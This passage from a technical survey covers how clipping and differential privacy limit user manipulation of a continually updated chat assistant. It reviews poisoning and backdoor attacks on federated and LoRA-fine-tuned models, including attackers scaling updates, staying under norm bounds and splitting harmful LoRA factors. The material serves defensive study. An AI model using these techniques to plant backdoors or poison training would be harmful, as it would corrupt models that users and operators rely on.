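Clipping limits saboteurs and people with unusual needs alike. Suppose that 90 users propose +0.5 for some weight, and that 10 users, whose language the assistant handles badly, propose −8. The plain average is −0.35. Clipping with *C* = 1 changes it to +0.35, so the weight moves in the wrong direction for the people who most needed a change. The same result would be desirable if those 10 users were attackers.

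Two studies found this effect in trained models, although they clipped single examples instead of users. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reports that clipping and noise together reduce accuracy most for under-represented and complex groups, in several image and language tasks. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) attributes much of this uneven loss to clipping. When clipping shortens some changes more than others, the average changes direction. This does more harm than making the average too short, and the error compounds over training. An operator can at least record how often clipping affects each language or region.

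Amin and colleagues point out that very active people often behave differently from occasional ones, so limiting each user's examples changes what the training data represent as well as how much there is. Someone who works with the assistant all day may notice faults that a casual user never meets, yet the cap allows each of them only 5 ratings.

The size of the distortion has a simple bound. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026) applies per-user clipping to a bandit algorithm, a program that learns online which option to show from the rewards that follow, and states the bound for each batch. In the notation used here, clipping moves the average by at most

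[sum over users of max(0, ‖*g*‖ − *C*)] / *N*.

Only users whose changes exceed the threshold add to the bound. With a threshold of 1, if 1,000 of the assistant's 100,000 users send changes of length 3 and everyone else stays below 1, the bound is 1,000 × (3 − 1)/100,000 = 0.02. In a simulation with 10 interactions per user, limiting each user's total to about 3.2 instead of 10 kept 96.4% of the unprotected performance, even with privacy noise.

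*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile, such as the median, leaves a bias that further training doesn't remove. Changing the quantile over time can control the bias. But a schedule that clips less and less also lets attackers shift the model further, and a continually updated model has no final round to plan the schedule around.

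### Keeping count, and records with several owners

To limit how many examples each user contributes, the operator has to remember which users have reached the limit. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) explains why, on a stream of data, the memory needed grows at least in proportion to the number of over-active users. The chat assistant needs only a trivial amount, since one yes-or-no mark for each of 100,000 accounts takes 12.5 kilobytes. The requirement matters more for a system that has to process a very large stream with little memory.

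Some records belong to several people, such as an email thread or a document that a team edits with the assistant's help. Averaging each user's records then no longer limits a person's influence to their own average, because a shared record enters the average of every owner, and anyone who controls its text can affect them all. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) instead select a set of records in which nobody owns more than *k*. Finding the largest such set is computationally intractable in general, so they sort the records by number of owners, fewest first, and keep each one unless one of its owners already has *k* records in the set.

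They tested the rule on about 1.7 million abstracts of research papers, counting every author as an owner. A limit of 2 abstracts per author kept 370,019 abstracts (22%), and a limit of 3 kept 475,831 (28%). Both selections were about 98.7% as large as the largest possible under the same limit. The rule's bias towards abstracts with few authors was a bigger problem. Papers with more authors made better training data, so a model trained on the rule's selection did noticeably worse than one trained on a random sample of the same size.

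For larger collections, *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among many machines. They check records in parallel and accept a record only if it would not put any of its owners over their limit.

This research was designed for privacy, where the recipient of an email needs protection as much as its author does. For limiting influence, the relevant owners are the people who could have changed the content. If anyone else counts, an attacker who can name other people as co-owners could use up their allowances and keep their honest records out of training.

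### Length limits under attack

Most of the experiments with attackers come from *federated learning*, the method Gboard uses to learn from people's phones. Researchers in that field call clipping a *norm bound*, because "norm" is the mathematical word for length. An attacker who has taken over a device can send any change, which gives them more control than a chatbot user has by rating answers.

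Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained a digit recogniser on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 30 of them per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Because the server averaged 30 changes, the attacker multiplied its own by about 30 so that the average would replace the shared model with the attacker's version. In most rounds, 90% of honest changes had a length below 2. Capping the length of each change at 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected normal accuracy, but a cap of 5 did not stop it unless the server also added a little noise. After averaging, the attacker could move the model by up to 0.1 per round under the first cap and 0.17 under the second, so a small difference determined whether the attack worked.

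Later attackers learned to stay within the limit. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) targeted rare inputs that appear in few honest users' data. When the attacker carefully tuned the length of its changes, the attacks got past all five defences tested, including clipping. The researchers suggest that an attacker can insert the backdoor a little at a time over several rounds. When honest users had examples of the rare inputs, their training tended to erase the backdoor. The attack in *FTA* (2023) needed much smaller changes than earlier attacks. On three image tasks, a limit set near the average length of recent changes weakened the older attacks, but FTA largely kept its effect.

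Clipping has a much better record against attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy on everything. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tested such attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board*. With a norm bound, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets when the attacker controlled up to 1% of devices. Even when the strongest attack ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices, the drop in accuracy stayed below 5%, although accuracy did not fall at all under two rules that discard outlying changes. They also found that limiting the number of examples per device works very well by itself against attackers who can only poison data. They did not test backdoors, so their results provide little evidence about attackers with a narrow target.

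They also argue that earlier research assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Controlling 25% of the phones that use Gboard would mean controlling 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a more realistic share for attackers who poison data, and 0.01% for those who take over the devices themselves. This argument relies on phones being expensive to buy or hack. For the chat assistant, 0.1% of users is 100 accounts, which may cost very little to register.

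Work since 2025 has looked at what to combine with a length limit. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) combines keeping deviations small with further training on clean data, which may remove a backdoor that attackers could insert only weakly. In one test with an image classifier, training on 2,000 clean examples removed a backdoor planted by one attacker among 20 participants. That attacker had not adapted to the defence, and the method requires clean data that the operator can trust.

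Participants who fine-tune a language model often train only a small set of extra weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found that traditional statistical defences fail in this setting. It instead trains a classifier to recognise malicious updates, but warns that the classifier may become less reliable as the shared model changes, which happens constantly in a model that keeps learning.

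With LoRA, a participant sends two tables of numbers, A and B, and only their product changes the model, so the operator has to multiply them first and then clip the resulting change. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which A and B each look normal but their product is harmful, and demonstrates it on three families of language models. To see how this can happen, suppose A and B are single numbers. If some honest users send 10 and 0.1, and others send 0.1 and 10, the product is always 1 and a value of 10 looks ordinary in either place. An attacker who sends 10 and 10 gets a product of 100, and a server that checks A and B separately would accept it.

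## Adding noise: what differential privacy promises about manipulation

Clipping limits how far one account can move the weights, but a tiny movement can still change the output of a model that is nearly tied between answers. The operator can solve this problem by adding random noise several times larger than anything one account can contribute. The noise then mostly determines which answer such a model gives, and the account's data barely change the odds.

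*Differential privacy* (DP) gives "barely alter the odds" a precise meaning. Researchers introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it, and later applied it to training models. It also limits manipulation, because someone whose data hardly affect the model can't steer it far.

### The definition

With random noise, training twice on the same data gives two different models, so the definition concerns the chance that training produces a model of a certain kind. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one unit of data. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

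Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

(This ε is unrelated to the earlier ε, which was the share of poisoned data.) The inequality also holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped, so one unit of data cannot raise or lower the chance of any result by much more than a factor of e^ε. The small allowance δ covers cases where the chance changes by more than that factor.

Let *S* be the set of models that endorse a particular false claim, and suppose that training without one user's data produces such a model 1% of the time. Ignoring δ, that user can raise the chance to at most 1.105% if ε is 0.1, and to at most 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is 2,981 times the original chance, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

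The unit can be a record, which gives an item-level guarantee, or a user, which gives a user-level guarantee. Definitions also differ on whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a unit or by replacing one. If the definition covers only adding and removing, a new fake account counts as one change, but an existing user who switches from honest to poisoned data counts as two, a removal and an addition.

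The guarantee also covers whatever the operator later does with the model, as long as those steps don't use the protected data again. Because of this property, called *post-processing*, the limit on each user's influence applies to the model's answers as well as its weights. The property also helps when a model learns in stages. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) note in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that when the sensitive data are people's preferences, an operator can add the noise while training the model that predicts those preferences. A chatbot trained on the predictions is then covered too. But if users' prompts also enter the chatbot's training, they need separate protection.

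### From clipping to a guarantee

The standard procedure, DP-SGD, adds two things to ordinary training in small steps: clipping and noise. ("SGD" is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a random part of the data at each step.) For an item-level guarantee, each step runs as follows:

1. Include each record in the batch with a fixed probability *q*, independently of the others.
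2. Compute each record's gradient and clip it to length *C*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. To every entry of the sum, add a random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ*C*.
5. Divide by the expected number of records in the batch and update the weights.

To give a user-level guarantee, the program samples users instead of records and clips each user's average gradient. In the federated version, called DP-FedAvg, each phone sends one change for the server to clip. *DP-LAC* (2026) describes DP-FedAvg as the de facto standard in that field.

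To see why this works, consider one step that includes every user. Adding a user shifts the sum by at most *C* in some direction. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so only its component along that shift matters. Measure positions along the shift in units of *C*. Without the user, the noisy sum follows a bell curve centred on 0, and with the user the curve is centred on 1. Both have standard deviation σ. At position *t*, the second curve is higher than the first by a factor of

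exp[(*t* − ½) / σ²].

With σ = 5, this factor exceeds e only when *t* is above 25.5. A draw from the curve centred on 1 lands that far out, 4.9 standard deviations above the centre, about once in two million times. One such step therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000005. Gaussian noise needs a δ because the factor grows without limit in the tail. By the same calculation, lowering ε to 0.1 with the same δ requires σ of about 49, or about ten times as much noise.

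The threshold *C* does not affect ε because the noise scales with *C*. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the noise but leaves ε unchanged. Random sampling also lets the operator reach the same ε with less noise. If a user has a 1% chance of entering each batch, most steps don't use that user's data. But this calculation assumes that each batch is sampled randomly, and many programs instead shuffle the data once and read it in fixed batches. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, did this in their experiments and warned against reporting guarantees for sensitive data on that basis, because shuffling can protect less than the calculation suggests.

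In any one direction, the noise is small compared with the combined effect of all users, but it adds up across a model's many weights. For the chat assistant, with *C* = 1, 100,000 users and σ = 5, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.00005, five times the largest movement one user can cause. If the assistant has 7 billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 4.2, while all the users together can move the weights by at most 1. If the operator trains a million extra weights and freezes the rest, the length falls to 0.05. This is why private training of language models usually adjusts only a small set of weights, although length may overstate the damage, since much of the noise lies in directions that hardly affect the answers.

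An operator can learn even fewer numbers from users. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), users' emails determine only the proportions in which to mix public datasets. Each user's clipped and noised contribution changes those proportions instead of the model's weights.

### When one user has many records

A guarantee for one unit implies a weaker guarantee for several. Changing *k* units one at a time multiplies the odds by at most e^ε each time, so for groups of size *k* the procedure is differentially private with

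group ε = *k* × ε

group δ = δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This rule, *group privacy*, shows why an item-level guarantee fails to limit heavy users. Suppose the chat assistant's operator advertises ε = 0.1 per rating. A user who gives 5 ratings has an ε of 0.5 and can change the chance of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. For the user who gives 500, ε is 50, and the factor is about 5 followed by 21 zeros. In the Enron emails, where one person sent 5,049 messages, the same guarantee per message would give that sender an ε of 505. An advertised ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator states whether it applies to each item or each user.

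The general rule can be too pessimistic for DP-SGD. It multiplies δ by roughly e^(*k*ε), so an operator who wants a fixed δ for each user has to start from a much smaller one per record, which raises ε. Charles and colleagues calculated the exact user-level guarantee for DP-SGD when the number of examples per user is limited. With their method, ε grew nearly linearly with that number in settings where the general rule made it grow exponentially. This makes clipping each example separately more practical, but even with linear growth, a user with 500 records gets a very weak guarantee.

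In reinforcement learning, the unit can also be a single answer, because a program may sample several answers to one prompt and train on all of them. If it clips each answer separately, a prompt with eight answers can contribute 8 × *C*. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the gradients of all the answers to a prompt and clip the result once, so the number of answers doesn't affect ε. Their guarantee covers one prompt, so a user who supplies 20 prompts can have 20 times the influence it allows for one.

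### How far changed records can push a model

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive a limit on what an attacker can achieve from the definition of differential privacy. They describe the attacker's goal by a score that is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the chat assistant to endorse a false claim, the score could be the share of its answers that reject the claim. The attacker may know the entire training set and how the noise is generated, but not which random numbers the program will draw. The attacker may also change, add or delete up to *k* records.

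Write *J*(*D*) for the average cost after training on the clean data *D*, averaged over the noise, and *J*(*D̃*) for the average cost after training on the poisoned data *D̃*. Suppose first that the cost is never negative, that δ is zero and that the attacker changes one record. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the total, over all levels *a* from zero upwards, of the chance that the quantity exceeds *a*:

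*J*(*D*) = ∫ Pr[cost > *a*] d*a*.

For each level *a*, the models whose cost exceeds *a* form a set, so the definition of DP applies to them. Their chance under the clean data is at most e^ε times their chance under the poisoned data. Adding this up over all levels gives *J*(*D*) ≤ e^ε × *J*(*D̃*), or

*J*(*D̃*) ≥ e^(−ε) × *J*(*D*).

An attacker who changes *k* records can do this *k* times in a row, which gives

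*J*(*D̃*) ≥ e^(−*k*ε) × *J*(*D*).

To cut the cost by a factor τ, the attacker therefore needs at least ln(τ)/ε changed records.

| ε | Records needed to halve the cost | Records needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | At least 70 | At least 231 |
| 0.1 | At least 7 | At least 24 |
| 1 | At least 1 | At least 3 |
| 8 | At least 1 | At least 1 |

The table shows what the theorem rules out. At ε = 1, the theorem allows a single record to halve the cost, though such a record may not exist.

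With a user-level guarantee, the same argument applies to users. The bound weakens exponentially with the number of attackers, so withstanding *k* of them requires an ε of about 1/*k* or less, which is about 0.05 for 20 hostile accounts. Even at 1/*k*, the attackers could still cut the cost to 37% of its original value.

The operator's own limit for the chat assistant, which lets 20 accounts raise endorsement of a false claim by at most 2 percentage points in 30 days, is stricter still. The theorem's argument works in both directions, so 20 accounts can multiply the average endorsement rate by at most e^(20ε). If the assistant endorses the claim 5% of the time without the attack, the rate may rise to 7%, which requires

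ε ≤ ln(7/5) / 20 ≈ 0.017.

If the assistant starts with a 50% rejection rate, that rate may fall only to 48%, so ε has to be about 0.002. This ε must cover everything the accounts contribute to all the updates in those 30 days.

Because DP limits ratios, it protects best against outcomes that were already unlikely. With ε at 0.05, 20 accounts can raise the average rate of a dangerous answer from 0.01% to at most 0.027%, but the same ε is far too weak for the claim the assistant endorses half the time. These limits apply to averages over the noise, so a particular draw can still produce a model that endorses the claim more often.

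### What δ takes away

DP-SGD has a positive δ, and the theorem then needs another condition, that the cost never exceeds some maximum. Otherwise a rare failure could come with an unlimited change in cost. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, as a share of answers does, the bound for one changed record becomes

*J*(*D̃*) ≥ e^(−ε) × [*J*(*D*) − δ].

Each changed record now subtracts a further fixed amount from the bound, so the bound eventually reaches zero. With δ = 0, no finite number of records can bring the expected cost to zero. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.000001 and an assistant that rejects the claim 95% of the time, the bound reaches zero at 116 records. By then, e^(−*k*ε) alone would have allowed the cost to fall below 0.001%, so a δ this small weakens the guarantee very little.

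A larger δ is more dangerous. In an extreme case, a procedure could pick one of 100,000 users at random and publish whatever model that user wants. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000, because changing one user's data affects the result only if the procedure picks that user. Twenty attackers would have a 0.02% chance of complete control. An operator should therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of users, and lower still if the harm would be disastrous.

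### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how close a real attack comes to the bound. They tested two older methods that add noise once instead of at every step. One adds it to the function that training minimises, and the other to the finished model. The models were small statistical models rather than language models. The attack picked records that seemed influential and repeatedly adjusted them, within the allowed range, to bring the model closer on average to the attacker's goal.

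One test used medical measurements from 310 orthopaedic patients and a model that predicts whether a patient's spine is abnormal. The attacker wanted it to classify 10 similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. With ε at 0.1 and up to 100 poisoned records, the attack succeeded against both methods, bringing the average cost below the researchers' threshold of 0.69. In another test, the attacker wanted a model trained on 1,598 red wines to give a low-quality wine a high score. With ε at 1, poisoning 100 of the records, about 6%, substantially lowered the cost.

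These attackers controlled a large share of the data, but none came near the theorem's limit. For an attacker with 100 records at ε = 0.1, that limit is about a 22,000-fold reduction in the cost. The researchers suggest that their attack may be too weak, or that the bound is loose because it uses only the definition of DP and ignores how the particular learner works.

One of their smaller tests indicates that noise can hinder an attacker more than the bound guarantees. The attacker tried to move a model with two weights to a chosen target, and the error was measured as half the squared distance from that target. Changing 10 of the 317 records left an average error of 3.43. Changing all 317 reduced it to 1.20, although the theorem would permit almost zero. Without noise, the poisoned data would have produced a model with an error of only about 0.08. Most of the remaining error therefore came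 from the noise, which also moves models away from the targets of honest users.

In another test with 100 poisoned records, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 made the attack more effective and brought it closer to the bound. An operator with a large ε may therefore have more protection than the theorem guarantees, but would need to test to confirm it.

### Certificates for a number of hostile users

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to whole users. It assumes that attackers fully control their own devices and can send any change, but that a trusted server clips every change and adds noise. The paper derives two kinds of *certificate* (a proven statement that holds for every attack by a limited number of users).

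The first, certified attack inefficacy, extends Ma and colleagues' theorem from records to users. For a given cost on clean data, a smaller ε always raises the minimum cost the attackers must accept, and the experimental results were consistent with this. A model that has learned almost nothing can score very well on this measure because it is useless to everyone, including the attacker.

The second, certified prediction, concerns a classifier's answer to a particular input. Train many models with fresh noise and average their confidence in each answer. Call the average for the leading answer *F*₁ and for the runner-up *F*₂. If δ is zero, *k* hostile users can lower the first by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε) and raise the second by the same factor. The leading answer stays ahead as long as

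*k* < ln(*F*₁ / *F*₂) / (2ε).

A smaller ε can reduce the number of hostile users an answer is certified against, because the extra noise can make the model less confident. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. The formula certifies the answer against 10 hostile users. If the operator halves ε to 0.05 and the extra noise moves the averages to 0.6 and 0.4, the formula certifies it against only 4. If the averages had stayed the same, halving ε would have roughly doubled the number.

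Xie and colleagues found this pattern on three datasets. They trained models to tell handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST) and aeroplanes from birds (CIFAR), with 200 simulated users each, and to classify tweets from 805 accounts as positive or negative. The certificates covered the most attackers when ε was about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for the photographs and 0.22 for the tweets. At that ε, the digit model was still 97% accurate and its certificates covered up to about 4 attackers, or 2% of the users. When the users' data differed more, the models' predictions were less certain and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

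The team also ran real attacks, including mislabelled data, backdoors, and backdoors split among several attackers. Some attackers multiplied their changes by 50 or 100, which made little difference because the server clipped them. The measured damage was close to the certified limit with few attackers and well below it with many.

The choice of unit mattered greatly here too. With ε near 0.4 on the digits, the user-level certificate covered attackers who held an estimated 1,250 poisoned images in total, while an item-level certificate covered about 12. The comparison is rough, since the item-level test had only 10 users, but it shows how much more poison a user-level guarantee can cover when that poison is concentrated in a few accounts.

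Certifying a prediction takes a lot of computation because the certificate applies to an average over many training runs. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each certificate. Even then, a standard correction for chance at 99% confidence lowers *F*₁ by about 0.05 and raises *F*₂ by as much. With a single model, the correction would be about 1.5, which is larger than the range from 0 to 1, so the certificate would guarantee nothing. Each additional model also uses the private data again, which weakens the privacy guarantee. The operator of a large chat assistant could not retrain it 1,000 times for every daily update, so they would have to rely on the limits on average behaviour, which follow from ε and δ alone.

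### What user-level noise costs a language model

Ganesh and Charles (*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, 2025) write that a user-level guarantee needs significantly more noise than an item-level one, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. Chua and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2, a small language model, using the Enron emails and a set of book summaries in which each book counted as one user. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) when the program clips each user's average gradient.

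| User-level ε | Emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |

Most of the loss appears between no noise and ε = 8, which guarantees almost no protection against manipulation. The smallest ε tested, 0.5, is still ten times the value needed against 20 hostile accounts. On the book summaries, lowering ε from 8 to 0.5 added very little loss, so an operator who has already accepted some noise may be able to get a stronger guarantee without losing much more.

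Private training can still improve a model. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and on news articles. Both of their user-level methods produced a better model than no fine-tuning. Clipping per user again generally worked better than clipping per example.

Noise also reduces the best model size for a given amount of computation, typically by a factor of at least ten, according to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025).

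The results for learning from rewards are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve problems whose answers a program could check. With ε = 8 for each problem, private training achieved 85% of ordinary training's improvement on one set of mathematics problems and 90% on another, but only 45% on common-sense questions. On the first set, the noise needed for ε = 1 reduced performance by at most another 1.2 percentage points. But the guarantee covers only one problem, so someone who contributed 20 problems would have a user-level ε of up to 20 even with ε = 1 for each problem.

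For a given σ, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the number of users, so a service with ten times as many users gets the same ε with a tenth of the noise. The Enron data contain only about 18,000 senders, so a service with 100 million users could use a far smaller ε than these experiments did.

### A limit on change, whatever the truth

Differential privacy (DP) limits the difference between a model trained with a user's data and one trained without it. It doesn't require either model to be good. A program that ignores its users' data and always publishes the same false answers satisfies the definition with ε = 0. If most users honestly believe a falsehood, a private model can learn it from them. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone might use a DP guarantee to justify releasing a model without further review, although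 the guarantee does not address fairness, representativeness or content safety.

Noise can make a model's output less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and prompted it to write articles on given subjects. They split its answers into single claims and used another model to check each claim against the original article. The privacy guarantee was item-level, covering individual passages of 512 tokens.

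| Training | Correct claims, AI subjects | Correct claims, science subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI subjects, which were mostly too recent for the original model to know, noise at ε = 8 removed all the benefit of fine-tuning. Human judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The noise spread the model's probability over more possible next words, and the model wrote false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out. Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal this, because the private model often scored better on subjects where it was less accurate. The model retained facts it had learned before fine-tuning about as well with noise as without.

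Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data, and under the stricter settings even the highest frequencies they tried were not enough. This also makes it harder for users to correct a model that learns from them. If only one user knows that the chat assistant gives the wrong dose for a medicine, that user's correction is limited as much as a lie about the dose would be, and the assistant will probably not learn it until many other people report the same error.

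## Keeping the limit as updates accumulate

Clipping and noise limit how much a user can shift the model in one update, but if the model keeps learning, a user who stays within the cap can push again the next day. With *C* = 1, a step size of 1 and 100,000 users, one account can move the chat assistant's weights by 0.00001 a day, or 0.00365 a year if it always pushes in the same direction. More frequent updates make this worse, and a service with five-hour rounds, like Cursor's, runs 1,752 updates a year instead of 365.

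Suppose again that the assistant endorses a false claim half the time. If the claim's log-odds rise by 10 per unit of movement, 20 accounts can raise that rate by 1.5 percentage points in 30 days, which is within the operator's 2-point limit. In a year, they can raise it to 67%. If the log-odds rise by 1,000 per unit, a single account can raise the rate from 50% to 97% in a year. A limit of 2 points every 30 days would still let the shift accumulate, to about 24 points in a year.

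These figures leave out honest users' reactions to the altered model. If honest feedback undoes 1% of one account's accumulated deviation each day, the deviation levels off at 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001. Reactions can also enlarge the deviation, for instance when a recommender shows a product more often and so collects more clicks on it. If these reactions enlarge the deviation by 1% a day, it reaches 0.037 after a year, ten times the simple sum. The operator can't tell from the clipping threshold which of these will happen.

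### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy also weakens with repetition. The rules for combining the guarantees of several steps are called *composition* rules, and the simplest one adds up the values of ε and of δ. With σ = 5, one daily update had ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000005, so 365 updates have an ε of at most 365 and a δ 365 times as large. This bound is too pessimistic because it assumes an extremely unlucky draw of the noise every day.

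A more precise method tracks the whole distribution of the *privacy loss* *L*, the natural logarithm of the factor by which one user's data changed the probability of the result that training produced. For the single Gaussian step described earlier, that factor was exp[(*t* − ½)/σ²]. Since *t* follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, *L* follows one with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ².

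*Zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP) summarises such a distribution in one number, ρ. In a form equivalent to the definition in *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP*, a procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one user's data and every *s* > 0,

average of e^(*sL*) ≤ e^(*s*(*s* + 1)ρ).

If the loss *L* follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, the average of e^(*sL*) exactly equals the right-hand side, so a Gaussian step has ρ = 1/(2σ²). When a program takes several steps with fresh noise, the losses add, so the averages of e^(*sL*) multiply and the values of ρ add.

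To return to ε, the operator needs the chance that *L* exceeds it. The definition implies that this chance is at most exp[−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)]. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the conversion in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022):

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the chat assistant, σ = 5 gives ρ = 0.02 a day. With δ still at 0.0000005, an account that contributes every day has the following totals:

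| Period | ρ | ε by the formula | ε by simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.6 | 6.5 | 30 |
| 1 year | 7.3 | 27.9 | 365 |

The formula gives a far smaller total than addition, but an ε of 27.9 still allows one account to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a trillion. To stop 20 accounts from raising a 5% endorsement rate above 7%, the operator needed an ε of about 0.017 for everything each account contributes in 30 days, which requires a σ of about 1,700. With a million trainable weights, each day's noise would have a length of about 17, while all 100,000 users together can move the weights by at most 1. With 100 million users, the same σ would give noise of length 0.017.

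This accounting covers the reactions of honest users, which a sum of clipped contributions leaves out. If a run with the attacker's data and a run without it have published the same models so far, honest users have seen the same thing in both and respond the same way. The next update then differs only by the attacker's own clipped contribution, and the noise was chosen to hide a contribution of that size. The argument holds even if the attacker chooses each contribution after studying the latest model, but only if honest users react to the published models and not to the attacker directly.

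### Running sums in a tree

DP-SGD needs less noise when it samples users at random, but a live service can rarely do this. People use a chat assistant when they like, and an attacker can use it every day. Phones usually join federated training only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL, a method whose guarantee holds for data in any order, even one an attacker chooses. The name comes from "follow the regularised leader", an older online learning method.

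In plain training, today's weights equal the starting weights plus the step size times the sum of all changes so far, so DP-FTRL only needs to keep this running sum accurate. If the program adds fresh noise every day, the sum after a year contains 365 noise terms, whose combined standard deviation is √365, or about 19, times that of one day's noise.

DP-FTRL instead stores sums over blocks of days and adds noise once to each sum. For eight days, it stores a sum for each single day, for the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for days 1–4 and 5–8, and for all eight days. These blocks form a binary tree, in which each block longer than a day joins two smaller ones. To total the first seven days, DP-FTRL adds three stored sums: days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7. A user who contributed only on day 3 appears in four sums: day 3, days 3–4, days 1–4 and days 1–8.

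Over *n* rounds, a single contribution enters at most log₂(*n* + 1) sums, rounded up. Each of these sums has its own noise, so

ρ = ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ / (2σ²).

For 365 days the logarithm rounds up to 9, so each sum needs three times the original daily noise to keep the same ρ. The total for day 365 combines only six stored sums, so its noise is 3 × √6, or about 7 times the original daily noise, compared with 19 times for fresh noise. The advantage grows with time, and after 2,000 rounds the tree's total has at most 10.5 times the original noise, compared with 45 times for fresh noise.

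In tests on images and Stack Overflow posts, Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL did better than DP-SGD without random sampling at every level of privacy. When ε was large, it even did better than DP-SGD with random sampling.

### Spacing out a user's contributions

This calculation assumed that each user contributes once. Someone who pushes the model in the same direction every day can change the sum for days 1–256 by as much as 256*C*, so the noise in the tree has to hide a much larger change. If users may contribute on all 365 days, the year-end total has about 2.5 times as much noise with the simplest version of the tree as with fresh daily noise. Repeated contributions are also easy to miscount. Kairouz and colleagues had to correct the first published version of their paper because they had overlooked that one user can contribute to the same stored sum more than once.

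Operators therefore set a *minimum separation*, the smallest number of rounds between two contributions by the same user. The population size limits how long it can be. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million phones with 6,500 taking part in each round. After about 153 rounds every phone has had a turn, so a longer separation would leave too few phones to continue.

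Separation between a user's contributions reduces the noise but not a persistent attacker's share of the learning. If the chat assistant accepts feedback from each account once a week, about 14,000 of its 100,000 users contribute to each daily update. Dividing by 14,000 makes each contribution count seven times as much, so the attacker can still move the weights by about 0.00365 in a year. If the operator keeps dividing by 100,000, every user's total effect over the year falls to a seventh, and the attacker's share stays the same.

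Later methods improve on the tree by making new noise cancel part of the old. In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, Choquette-Choo, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) derived the best such noise for estimating an average with step size η. The resulting error due to noise is on the order of η² ln²(1/η)/ρ, compared with η/ρ for independent noise. With η = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, that is about a fifth as much.

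They also note that a fixed amount of noise is enough for an endless stream if the program uses each example only once. This is a lifetime guarantee, but applying it to whole users would mean each person could contribute only once.

One of these methods requires knowing the number of rounds and the separation in advance, and it stores several hundred arrays of past noise, each as large as the model. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a version that stores about four such arrays and can run for any number of rounds, which suits a model that never stops learning. For an Indonesian keyboard model, this version lowered ρ from 0.94 to 0.20 and was practically as accurate as the tree.

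### What private online learning costs

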